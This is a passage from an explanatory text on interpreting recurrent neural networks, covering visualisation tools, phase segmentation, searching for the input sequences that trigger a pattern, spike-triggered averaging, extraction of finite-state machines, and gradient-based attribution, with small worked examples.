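With ten groups of 60 neurons, even a sorted heat map is a lot to take in for every sentence. RNNVis, the tool in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, draws one small bar chart per word instead, with one bar for each of the groups it formed from the words that change them. The bars combine three quantities. The first is stored information, which adds up the positive and negative values in group $G$ separately:

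$$\alpha^{+}_t = \sum_{j \in G,\; h_{t,j} > 0} h_{t,j}, \qquad \alpha^{-}_t = \sum_{j \in G,\; h_{t,j} < 0} h_{t,j}$$

Updated information is the change in each sum since the previous step:

$$\Delta\alpha^{\pm}_t = \alpha^{\pm}_t - \alpha^{\pm}_{t-1}$$

Preserved information estimates how much of the old activity is still there:

$$\beta_t = \sum_{j \in G} |h_{t-1,j}| \, \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{h_{t,j}}{h_{t-1,j}}\right)\right)$$

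A neuron whose activity shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.9 to $\beta_t$. Activity that grows counts as fully preserved, and activity that changes sign counts as fully lost. A neuron that was at zero adds nothing because it had no activity to preserve. "Information" is a loose name for all of these sums of activity, since a neuron's inactivity can also be informative.

Each bar extends above and below a zero line to show the group's average positive and negative activity, and a coloured cap shows the latest change. A marker above the bar shows $\beta_t$ as a share of the group's current activity. The example has only positive values, so one sum is enough:

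| Step | Input | Stored | Updated | Preserved | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | blank | 1.40 | +0.40 | 0.90 | 64% |
| 3 | B | 2.51 | +1.11 | 1.31 | 52% |

The share in the last column drops at step 3 because B adds so much new activity, even though the group keeps 1.31 of its previous 1.40, or 94%. The marker therefore shows what fraction of the present activity is old. To measure how much the group forgot, one would divide the retained activity by the previous total instead.

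The bars also can't show whether the group has the pattern. A total of 2.51 could come from (0.81, 1.70), which has it, or from (0.51, 2.00), which doesn't. Averaging causes a similar problem in large groups, where one neuron's strong response barely changes the bar. An earlier design of RNNVis gave larger groups wider bars, but the experts consulted during its development found the small groups hard to pick out.

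For an LSTM, the developers suggest using the gates instead of the clipped ratio, and this is clearly better. Suppose a cell holds 1.0, the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate value is 0.9. The cell has erased its old content, but its new value is 0.9, so the ratio would be 0.9, as if 90% of the old content had been preserved. Multiplying the old value by the forget gate correctly gives zero.

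### Lining the plot up with inputs and events

The recorded state $h_t$ already includes the effect of input $x_t$, so it belongs directly above that input in the plot. At the same position, the network predicts the next input. A neuron that helps predict a closing bracket may therefore become more active one position before the bracket, and a plot that shifts the activity one step later would make it look like a response to the bracket.

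LSTMVis lets users add annotation tracks, which are extra rows under the text that might show parts of speech, the network's top predictions, or the correct answer to some question about the text. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 neurons on strings of digits and brackets, nested up to four deep, and added a track showing the true nesting depth. The lines moved mostly at brackets, and several neurons were above the threshold at the fourth level. Without the track, a reader would have to count brackets to find the depth. Another user, working on a model of protein binding sites in DNA, put seven tracks of predictions under one stretch of the genome.

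A track shows which input arrived at a step, but a change in the group's activity at that step may be a delayed effect of an earlier input, like the rise at the blank in the example.

When a researcher lines up many sequences on an event, the choice of event can change the result a lot. These are neuron 2's values for two sequences lined up on A:

| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
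| A, B, blank | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| A, blank, B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| Average | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.45 |

The average climbs fairly steadily, although in both sequences the neuron makes one big jump when B arrives. Aligning the sequences on B makes the jump visible, because the average then goes from 0.25 to 1.60 in a single step. No single event suits the whole group, though, since A is the better choice for neuron 1, whose values after A are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.81 in both sequences.

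With more sequences, the average can be misleading. Suppose one neuron switches from 0 to 1 at a random moment in the ten steps after an event, while another climbs by a tenth at every step. Their averages are nearly identical. Plotting each sequence as its own row shows the difference, especially if the rows are sorted by when a second event happened and a tick marks that event in each row. If the second event triggers the switch, the plot of the switching neuron has a sharp edge that follows the ticks.

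Some researchers stretch or squeeze the time between two events so that both events line up across sequences. This helps when sequences vary in length, but it distorts decay. A neuron that loses a tenth of its value per step will seem to fade at different speeds in sequences that were stretched or squeezed by different amounts.

### An agent's memory beside its video

When the input is video, the video itself is the natural annotation track. DRLViz has a single slider that moves through the heat map, the frames the agent saw, the probabilities of its actions and its position on a map. The simulator provides further timelines, such as the agent's health and whether an item is in view.

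Jaunet and colleagues built their tool around an agent in a version of the video game *Doom*. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and it sees only what is in front of it. Three experts each spent 35 minutes with the tool. One of them noticed two neurons that became active four steps before the agent picked up the health pack and stayed active until the end. He thought they recorded that the agent had the health pack, but since they became active before the pickup, they may equally well have signalled that the agent was about to reach it. Such details are easy to see with a shared slider but would be lost in an average.

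Another expert found a neuron that changed from blue to orange when the green armour came into view. In a second episode, the neuron was grey at the start, when no armour was in view, and he realised that in the first episode the agent had been looking at the red armour from the beginning. He concluded that the neuron responded to armour in general, and also to whether the agent had collected the green armour. His first explanation had fitted the first episode, so it is worth checking an explanation against several episodes before accepting it.

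The evaluation involved only three experts, one of whom had helped design the tool. Jaunet and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses to test elsewhere. One timeline also needs careful reading. It plots the agent's uncertainty as 1 minus the variance of its action probabilities, on a scale that supposedly runs from 0 to 1. With five actions, the variance can't exceed 0.16, so unless the tool rescales it, even a completely certain agent scores 0.84.

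### Dividing the activity into phases

A long recording is easier to read if something marks where one kind of activity ends and another begins. A hidden Markov model can do this automatically. It assumes that the network is always in one of a few phases, each with its own typical activity, and that a table $P$ gives the probability of moving from any phase to any other. Fitting the model to recorded hidden states gives every time step a phase label, which a researcher can draw as a coloured strip under the heat map. (The word "hidden" in the name refers to the phases and has nothing to do with the network's hidden state.)

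The table also shows how long phases last. If the probability of staying in a phase is 0.9 per step, the average stay is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ steps.

*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this on agents that land a simulated spacecraft. Dale's principle is the biological rule that a neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. The researchers built a recurrent network that follows this rule and compared it with an ordinary one. They fitted a model with five phases to each agent's hidden states, then checked the model's labels against six phases, such as braking and touchdown preparation, defined by fixed rules. For example, a step counts as braking if the main engine is firing, neither leg is on the ground and the craft isn't falling too fast.

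Normalised mutual information measured the agreement between the two sets of labels. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It was substantially higher for the restricted network. In the ordinary network, the activity repeated about every four steps in episodes of around 500 steps, and the labels switched back and forth with it. Here the strip of labels showed a real difference between the networks, since a network that cycles every four steps has little capacity to represent a slow descent.

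It is less clear that the difference comes from Dale's principle. The restricted agent whose activity Wang and colleagues plotted averaged about 45 points, and the ordinary one about −6, where random play gets −200. The ordinary agent tended to hover and rarely landed, so it passed through fewer phases. The rules also label a step "free fall" if it fits no other phase, and only 60% of the ordinary agent's steps fit another phase, compared with about 72% of the restricted agent's. Some rules also depend on which engine is firing, and the network chooses the engine from its hidden state, so some agreement between the phases and the network's activity is built in.

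A hidden Markov model will also divide up activity that has no phases. If a neuron's activity rises smoothly over 50 steps, the model cuts the rise into pieces whose boundaries mean very little. The easiest way to notice this is to look at the strip together with the original lines.

### A state matrix that looks like noise

These plots assume that single neurons, or sums of them, are worth looking at, but that assumption can fail for the matrix states of newer recurrent layers. For example, in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified version of Mamba, a recurrent layer used in language models, on lists of facts such as "A 6 B 3 C 7". The network then had to answer 6 when it received A again. A heat map of its state after it received the facts looked random.

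The reason is that the layer stores compressed versions of the facts. If $k_n$ and $v_n$ stand for the key and value of fact $n$, each a list with a single 1 at that symbol's place in the vocabulary, then the part of the state that holds the answers is roughly

$$S = \sum_n (E v_n)(\tilde{E} k_n)^\top$$

where $E$ and $\tilde{E}$ are matrices that turn these long lists into short ones. A case with two keys, two values and no compression already shows the effect. If $E$ and $\tilde{E}$ both rotate their input by 45 degrees, then storing value 1 under key 1 gives a matrix with 0.5 in all four cells. Nothing in a heat map of that matrix would point to the fact.

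Undoing the two transformations recovers it:

$$E^\top S \tilde{E} \approx \sum_n v_n k_n^\top$$

The result has a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key, with an entry near 1 for each stored fact and entries near 0 elsewhere. This works because the columns of $E$ are nearly at right angles to one another, as are those of $\tilde{E}$. In a trained network these matrices are mixed with other weights, so Koren and colleagues use the weights with which the layer reads its memory. This amounts to computing the layer's output for every possible query, and the resulting table closely matched the list of facts.

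The match is never exact, because the compressed facts interfere with one another. For a matrix of size $D \times N$ holding $N_f$ facts, the theory for a single question puts the typical error in an answer at about

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{N_f + N}{N D}}$$

where a correct entry is 1. With 16 facts and a 64 × 64 matrix, this is 0.14, so the facts would stand out clearly. With 1,000 facts it would be about 0.51, and in a large vocabulary many wrong entries would look as strong as the right ones.

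Koren and colleagues show the table at one moment, but applying the same projection at every step would give a line to plot for each entry. The line for "A 6" should stay near zero until that pair arrives, then jump to about 1 and remain there, since the simplified layer never erases anything. A full Mamba layer can erase stored information, and the lines would show when that happens.

The projection worked on a single linear layer with a synthetic task, where the researchers already knew which facts to look for. Deep in a language model, a layer's input combines many earlier words and computations, so the vocabulary may no longer provide the right labels for the rows and columns.

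## Finding the recorded sequences that precede a pattern

A plot shows what a group did during one sequence, but a recording may hold thousands, and the researcher wants to know which inputs tend to precede the pattern across all of them. Finding examples of the pattern is fairly easy. It is harder to tell whether the features they seem to share are specific to the pattern, because the same features may also occur often when the group is inactive.

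### Selecting a phrase and matching it

LSTMVis, the tool that draws one line per neuron, starts from a phrase that the user finds interesting. Strobelt and colleagues describe the search as follows:

1. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool keeps the neurons that are at $\ell$ or above at every word of the phrase. These form the set $S_1$.
2. The user can also require these neurons to be below $\ell$ at the word just before the phrase, at the word just after it, or both.
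3. For any other passage, running from step $a$ to step $b$, the tool finds the neurons that are on throughout:

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

4. It ranks the passages by the size of the overlap, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. Ties go to the passage with the smaller $|S_1 \cup S_2|$, meaning fewer extra neurons, and then to the longer passage.

If the user set a limit in step 2, the other passages must meet it too. A recording of over a million words contains too many passages to score, so the tool first discards those in which few of the selected neurons are on. It then scores the rest and shows the best 50, one per row, with the number of overlapping neurons at each word.

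Step 2 is optional, but it matters a lot for finding the responsible inputs because it excludes neurons that turned on long before the passage and stayed on. With the limit on the left, every selected neuron crosses the threshold at the first word of the passage, so that word completed the input sequence that activated the neuron. The researcher still has to read backwards to see which earlier words were necessary.

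The ranking can favor passages in which many unselected neurons are also on. If the user selects three neurons, a passage with all three and 100 others on ranks above a passage with only two of the three on, although the second is probably more like the original. Dividing the overlap by the size of the union would give these passages scores of 0.03 and 0.67.

### Brackets, noun phrases and declined loans

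Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on their LSTM for nested brackets and digits. They selected an opening bracket and the digit 4 after it, at the fourth level of nesting, and the matches were fourth-level passages of various lengths. Each digit in this language equals its nesting depth, so neurons that just respond to the digit 4 could produce similar matches. However, the selected neurons were also on at an empty pair of brackets, which counts against that explanation. The neurons may still be tracking something other than depth, namely that another opening bracket cannot come next, because the language never goes deeper than four levels and this is true only at the fourth.

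The next test used a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, trained to predict the next word of *Wall Street Journal* text. Selecting "a very marked improvement", with the neurons turning off at the last word, returned only noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases.

Two selections are weak evidence, and Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis, so they checked it separately. They computed $S_1$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase of more than one word in a labelled part of the corpus, encoded each set as a binary vector, and applied PCA. The two kinds of phrase fell in largely separate regions of the plot. This is better evidence because nobody chose the phrases by hand. But noun phrases and verb phrases also contain different words, so a network whose state depended only on the latest word would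 probably separate them to some extent. A comparison with the word vectors alone would have helped.

Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016), in *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, used LSTMVis on a different kind of sequence. Their LSTM predicted the next event in business records, including a log of loan applications. They selected two adjacent events, the rejection of an application and the end of the case. Most matches were the same pair, but some had another event in between. The neuron therefore seems to mark the ending of rejected cases, even when the end doesn't immediately follow the rejection. A text search for the original pair would have missed the matches with an event in between, which is a good reason to search by activity.

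### Listing the most active windows

A simpler search doesn't need a starting phrase. The researcher scores every step by the group's activity, sorts the steps by score, and reads the window of inputs leading up to each of the highest-scoring steps. If several neighbouring steps score highly, the researcher keeps only the highest so that one passage doesn't fill the list.

The score should fit the pattern, so for "all neurons at 0.8 or more" it should be the lowest value in the group. The sum of the values can rank sequences wrongly. In the two-neuron network, B,A,A ends at (1.90, 0.75) and has a higher sum than A,blank,B (2.65 against 2.51), but only A,blank,B has the pattern.

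Window length matters too. Evermann and colleagues found that training on segments of 5 events instead of 20 barely changed how well their network predicted the loan log, so a five-event window is probably long enough for that log. In the two-neuron network, however, a long run of A's brings both neurons close to 10, and the group then keeps the pattern through 23 blanks, so a 20-step window could contain only blanks.

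Language-model researchers routinely use lists like this. One baseline method in *Circuit Insights* (2025) stores each feature's 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 of them to describe the feature. In a recording of five million tokens, those 1,000 activations are the top 0.02%, and the weaker ones left out may follow quite different inputs.

The two-neuron network shows how this goes wrong. There are 27 possible three-step sequences, and these nine end in the pattern:

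| Sequence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A,A,B | 1.71 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| A,A,A | 2.71 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A,B,A | 1.81 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A,A,blank | 1.71 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B,A,B | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| blank,A,B | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| A,B,B | 0.81 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| A,blank,B | 0.81 | 1.70 | 0.81 |
| A,B,blank | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.81 |

The top four sequences all contain at least two A's, so someone who read only those would conclude that the group needs two A's. But the other five contain just one, and three sequences with two A's don't have the pattern: B,A,A; A,blank,A; and blank,A,A. Sampling from the whole range of activity, including steps just below the threshold, would have shown that two A's are neither necessary nor sufficient.

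### Scoring a rule

A rule such as "an A before a B" claims to say when the pattern occurs, and two numbers measure how well it does so. Precision is the share of the sequences picked by the rule that have the pattern. Coverage, which most papers call recall, is the share of the sequences with the pattern that the rule picks. These are the scores for five rules on the 27 sequences:

| Rule | Picked | Picked, with pattern | Precision | Coverage |
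|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an A | 19 | 9 | 47% | 100% |
| Contains an A and a B | 12 | 7 | 58% | 78% |
| Contains two or more A's | 7 | 4 | 57% | 44% |
| An A before a B | 7 | 7 | 100% | 78% |
| An A before a B, or starts with A,A | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

The rule "an A before a B" is right every time, but it misses A,A,A and A,A,blank. Neither contains a B, so a researcher who checked only the sequences that match the rule would never find them. Judging rules by recall alone is the opposite mistake, because "contains an A" gets a perfect score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows algebraically that applying a label to more inputs can only raise recall, so a broad enough description always scores well.

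Adding a second rule for the missed cases is often sensible. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) uses rules in the other direction, to predict from neurons' values whether an image has some feature, but the arithmetic is the same. In its worked example, 4,000 of 7,203 images have the feature. One rule matches 2,900 of these and 31 others, for a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 72.5%. Another matches the remaining 1,100 and 221 others. No image matches both rules, so using both finds all 4,000 at a precision of about 94%.

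Precision means little without the base rate, which is how often the pattern occurs overall. Here it is 9 in 27, so a rule that picked sequences at random would already have a precision of about 33%, and 47% for "contains an A" is only a modest improvement. Patterns in real recordings are usually much rarer. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ is the coverage and $f$ is the share of steps without the pattern that the rule picks by mistake, then

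$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the pattern occurs at one step in 1,000, and a rule flags every occurrence but also flags 1% of the other steps. Its precision is then about 9%, meaning that only about 9% of the steps it flags contain the pattern. Accuracy doesn't show this problem, because the rule is right at 99% of steps, and a rule that never flags anything is right at 99.9%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same warning about accuracy, using cancer detection as its example.

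Some inputs are common throughout the recording. If the word "the" appears in 90% of the windows before a pattern, that is interesting only if it appears in far fewer windows elsewhere. To make this comparison, the researcher should read windows from randomly chosen steps alongside the top ones.

A rule can also score perfectly on the recorded data and still fail on longer sequences. The last rule in the table is exactly right for three-step sequences. Of the 81 four-step sequences, 41 have the pattern. The rule picks 37, of which 30 are right, so its precision falls to 81% and its coverage to 73%. One false positive is A,B,B,B, in which neuron 1 has decayed to 0.73 by the end. The rule also misses B,A,blank,blank, which ends at (0.81, 0.83) and so has the pattern, although B,A and B,A,blank do not. Neuron 2 is still rising because of the A while neuron 1 slowly falls, and for one step both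 are above 0.8.

Searching for counterexamples is therefore worthwhile. A researcher can swap two inputs, delete one or add a delay in sequences that fit the rule, then run the altered versions through the network. The two mistakes above suggest a better explanation, in which an A has to be recent enough for neuron 1 and early enough to have raised neuron 2, unless B's raised neuron 2 instead.

### Averaging the inputs before each occurrence

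Neuroscientists have long had a way to summarise thousands of windows at once. They record a neuron while showing an animal a changing stimulus, collect the stretch of stimulus before every spike (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires), and average these stretches. For a recurrent network, the event can be the moment when the group enters the pattern:

$$\bar{x}_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t \in E} x_{t-\ell}$$

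$E$ is the set of $N$ steps at which the pattern occurs, and $\bar{x}_\ell$ is the average input $\ell$ steps earlier. If each word has its own entry in $x$, which is 1 when that word arrives and 0 otherwise, then each entry of $\bar{x}_\ell$ is the fraction of the $N$ steps for which that word arrived $\ell$ steps earlier.

We can summarize the nine sequences by treating the final step of each as an event and computing each input's share at every step. A's share falls from 7/9 at the first step to 5/9 and then 2/9, while B's rises from 1/9 to 3/9 and then 5/9. Over all 27 sequences, each input's share is 1/3 at every step. So A's tend to come early in the nine sequences and B's late, which is roughly correct.

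If a neuron's chance of firing depends on a single weighted sum of the recent stimulus, and the stimulus is Gaussian white noise (random values, independent at every moment), then averaging the stimuli that preceded its spikes recovers those weights, given enough data. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, stress that this is a theorem. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, explain that the noise need not be Gaussian, as long as all stretches of stimulus of the same overall size are equally likely. If the stimulus is correlated in a simple enough way, the average can be corrected afterward.

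Text meets none of these conditions. "Of" often comes just before "the", so it will appear in the average for any event that happens at "the", whether or not the network uses it. Comparing that average with the average before random occurrences of "the" helps with this particular case. For sound or video, the researcher can feed the network noise, but noise may never activate a group that responds to speech.

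A more basic problem is that averaging can hide the sequences that activate a neuron. Suppose inputs A and B are equally common and coded as +1 and −1, and a neuron is active whenever the last two inputs differ. The sequences that activate it, A,B and B,A, average to zero at both steps. The average is also zero for a neuron that is active when the last two inputs are the same, and for the recording as a whole. Samengo and Gollisch give the example of a model of visual neurons that respond equally to light and dark contrast.

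Looking at the covariance of the inputs before each event can fix this. In the example, these are the covariance matrices for the last two inputs:

$$C_{\text{differ}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{same}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{all}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The method finds directions in which the inputs before an event vary more or less than inputs in general. *Thalamic neuron models encode stimulus information by burst-size modulation* does this by multiplying the event matrix by the inverse of the general matrix, which also corrects for correlations in the stimulus. Eigenvalues far from 1 mark these directions. For the first neuron, the eigenvalue is 2 for the difference between the two inputs and 0 for their sum. For the second neuron, it is 0 for the difference and 2 for the sum.

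Variable delays are probably the bigger obstacle in recurrent networks. Rajan and Bialek simulated a hearing neuron that responds to the power in a band of frequencies over a fairly long window. The covariance method returned many directions, all time-shifted copies of one filter. A neuron that stays on inside quotation marks would cause a similar problem if every active step counted as an event, because the opening mark could be 2 or 40 words back. Counting only the step at which the neuron turns on puts the mark at the same position in every window.

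When several histories lead to the same pattern, the researcher can also cluster the windows first and then average within each cluster. In the example with differing inputs, two clusters would recover A,B and B,A. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* applied this idea to retinal cells. On simulated cells with a realistic amount of data, its clustering method recovered separate components, while a method based on non-negative factorisation often returned mixtures.

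### Recurring chunks of activity

It is also possible to average the activity following a known input, and then look for that activity elsewhere. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) trained a recurrent network on a simple stream in which ABCD kept recurring among random E's, F's and G's. Averaging the hidden states over every occurrence of ABCD gave a template with one column for each letter:

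$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, h_{t_i},\; h_{t_i+1},\; h_{t_i+2},\; h_{t_i+3} \,\big]$$

Here $t_i$ is the step at which occurrence $i$ begins. The activity was very close to the template whenever ABCD arrived and far from it otherwise, so a threshold on the distance was enough to detect the chunk. The study also extracted recurring activity with two other methods, one of them unsupervised.

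A template uses every neuron's exact value and keeps the order of the steps, unlike the matching in LSTMVis. It works well if the network's activity is nearly the same each time the pattern occurs, which is likely for a fixed string in a simple stream. Even in that setting, the network seemed to use extra states to distinguish E's in different contexts. In the two-neuron network, the sequence A,B ends at (0.90, 1.50) after a blank and at (1.71, 2.20) after another A. Their average, about (1.31, 1.85), is not close to either. With natural text, it would make sense to check how much the activity varies between occurrences before trusting the average.

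### Extracting a finite-state machine

The methods so far return examples or summaries, but a finite-state machine can describe all the sequences that produce the pattern. It has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. If each state is also labeled "yes" or "no" for whether the group has the pattern there, the inputs along any route from the starting state to a "yes" state form a sequence that produces the pattern.

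*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) describes a recurrent network as a state machine. Every hidden state the network reaches becomes a state of the machine, and each input leads from one state to the next. Input histories that end at the same hidden state, such as blank,A,B and A,B in the two-neuron network, share one state of the machine. The machine is complete once every input from every state leads to an existing state.

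They trained a network of 100 neurons to report whether a string of 0s and 1s, up to ten digits long, contained an odd number of 1s. At first, the extracted machine grew into a tree with a separate branch for each input history. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the machine was finite, and the network then handled strings of up to 10,000 digits. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states would produce the same outputs for any further input. However, the task needs only two states.

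In most networks, hidden states rarely match this closely, so older methods cluster nearby ones. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) collects hidden states, clusters them, and takes the most common transition for each input. It splits a cluster when the same input leads from its members to different clusters. It also changes the network's design and training to make extraction easier, but those changes don't help someone studying an existing network.

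The number of clusters is hard to choose in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this choice by using an algorithm called L\*, which builds a machine from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a given sequence, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether the proposed machine is correct and, if not, where it fails.

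To check whether the machine proposed by L\* matches the network, the method roughly divides the hidden states into regions, which define a second machine to compare with the proposal. When the two machines give different results for a sequence, the method runs that sequence through the network. If the proposal was wrong, the sequence goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the regions were wrong, the method splits one and restarts the comparison. Every counterexample is therefore a sequence on which the network and the proposal differ, but agreement between the two machines doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

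They applied this to a network trained on balanced brackets, which had perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. Each early counterexample added one more level of nesting to the machine. The second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Another network recognised simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings. The search found within a few seconds that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples for the email network in 400 seconds.

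The method of Weiss and colleagues should carry over to neuron groups with little change, because it needs only a yes-or-no answer computed from the hidden state, such as whether both neurons are at 0.8 or more. Its search for counterexamples may be more useful than the machine it produces. For the email network, it produced a machine with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, but the mistakes the method had found were real. A similar problem is likely for any group that depends on slow decay. In the two-neuron network, for example, an accurate machine would have to count up to 24 blanks after a long run of A's.

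Large vocabularies are another difficulty because every state needs a transition for every input, and the email task had only 38 characters. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an extraction method for very large or infinite input sets. For agents, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a machine to the network's decisions on sampled runs, which limits the comparison to situations the agent meets.

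An extracted machine is also easier to reason about mathematically than the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves properties of machines extracted from its networks, but notes that the proofs apply to the networks only under extra conditions. A researcher who uses the machine to find a new triggering sequence should still run that sequence through the network to see whether the group responds.

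## Measuring how much each past input contributed

A search turns up sequences such as A, blank, B, but it leaves open how much each input in the sequence mattered. A plot seems to settle this, because it shows the neurons' values jumping at particular inputs. For neuron 2 in the two-neuron network, the jumps point to the wrong inputs:

| Step | Input | Neuron 2 | Change at this step | Contribution to the final value |
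|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | blank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | B | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Unlike the changes, which show when the value moved, the contributions show which inputs it came from. The rise at the blank is the delayed effect of A noted earlier. Only part of the jump at B comes from B, since 0.20 of it is a further rise in A's contribution.

Attribution means dividing an activation among the past inputs that contributed to it. Both of the last two columns add up to 1.70, so a correct total doesn't show that an attribution is correct. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) make a similar point in *Input Switched Affine Networks* about another method, which writes an LSTM's output as a sum of differences between steps. They call that division exact but not unique.

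### Exact division in a linear network

The contributions in the table come from substituting the update into itself. With $h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t$ and a starting state of zero, three steps give

$$h_3 = W^2 V x_1 + W V x_2 + V x_3$$

and in general

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} W^{t-s}\, V x_s$$

Each term contains a single input, so it is that input's contribution. In the small network, $V$ is the identity and

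$$W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0 \\ 0.70 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Input A at step 1 selects the first column, so it contributes 0.81 to neuron 1 and 0.70 to neuron 2 at step 3. These contributions don't depend on the other two inputs. If the update also adds a constant at every step, the constant needs its own entry in the table because it doesn't come from any input.

### One matrix per input

A purely linear network is a poor language model. Foerster and colleagues trained one to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, and it needed 3.1 bits per character, barely better than the 3.3 of a naive Bayes model. Their input-switched affine network keeps the exact division but is much more capable. Each possible input $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and its own constant $b_x$:

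$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

The same substitution gives the contribution of the input at step $s$:

$$\big(W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\big)\, b_{x_s}$$

In one example, the network had received "annual reve" and had to predict the next letter. The contributions from "reve" alone favoured "r", as in "reverse". Including the contributions from "annual" changed the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". The researchers could work this out simply by adding the contributions together.

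With about 1.3 million parameters, the network matched an LSTM on this text (1.58 bits per character against 1.59). It did worse with 80,000 parameters (1.92 against 1.85), and on a larger corpus its best result was 1.36 against the LSTM's 1.1. Using a separate matrix for each input also requires too many parameters when the vocabulary is large. The design is an option for someone who can choose which network to use, but it doesn't help with analyzing an existing one.

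The division is exact, but it doesn't separately measure how an input changes the effect of earlier ones. An input's contribution includes the effect of all later matrices, so when a later input changes an earlier one's effect, that change is counted in the earlier input's contribution. For example, suppose an input R has a matrix and a constant of all zeros. After A,A,R, the state is zero and so is every contribution, including R's, even though R is the reason the neurons are silent.

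### What nonlinearity breaks

In an LSTM, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there may be no single correct way to divide the total effect among the inputs.

The first is a gate. Suppose one input sets it to 0.8, another sets a signal to 0.5, and the neuron's value is their product, 0.4. Removing either input would make the value zero, so each seems to contribute the full 0.4. Those contributions add up to 0.8, twice the actual value.

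The other is saturation. Suppose two inputs each add 2 to a neuron's sum, so its value is $\tanh(4)$, or 0.999. Removing either one lowers the value only to $\tanh(2)$, or 0.964. Each input therefore seems to matter little, although together they produce nearly all the activity.

Attribution methods differ mainly in how they handle these two cases.

### Gradients through time

The gradient of the current state with respect to an earlier input is a product with one factor per step:

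$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\, \frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial h_{t-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{s+1}}{\partial h_s}\, \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_s}$$

Each factor between hidden states is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each neuron would change if each neuron one step earlier changed slightly. In the small network each Jacobian is $W$, so the gradient is $W^{t-s}V$.

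A gradient measures how sensitive the final value is to an input, not how much that input contributed. At the blank, neuron 2's gradient is 0.5 in the directions of both A and B, because adding a little of either would have raised the final value. Multiplying the gradient by the actual input gives 0.70, 0 and 1.00, which are the exact contributions. This method, called "gradient × input", is a reasonable default for nearly linear networks.

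Long products tend to shrink or grow exponentially. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves about 0.5% of the gradient after 50 steps, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117. In an LSTM, the most direct route through time runs along the cell state, where the factor at each step is the forget gate. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar result but also multiplies by an output-gate term at every step. This exaggerates the decay, because along the cell state that term applies only once, when the network reads the cell.

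A tiny gradient is correct if the network has forgotten the input. To show that gradients miss a contribution, one needs a network that demonstrably uses an early input. Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs to classify sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. The features were random noise except for a block that they shifted up for one class and down for the other.

With the block at steps 30 to 70, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between its gradient map and the sequence was 0.000. Even a perfect map would score well below 1, because the overlap score counts the noise as well as the block. But the map's distance from the correct answer was also poor, at 1.003, slightly worse than the 1 a blank map would get. The result for a block in the first 30 steps is less informative, because that LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time and may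 not have learned to use the block.

### Integrated gradients

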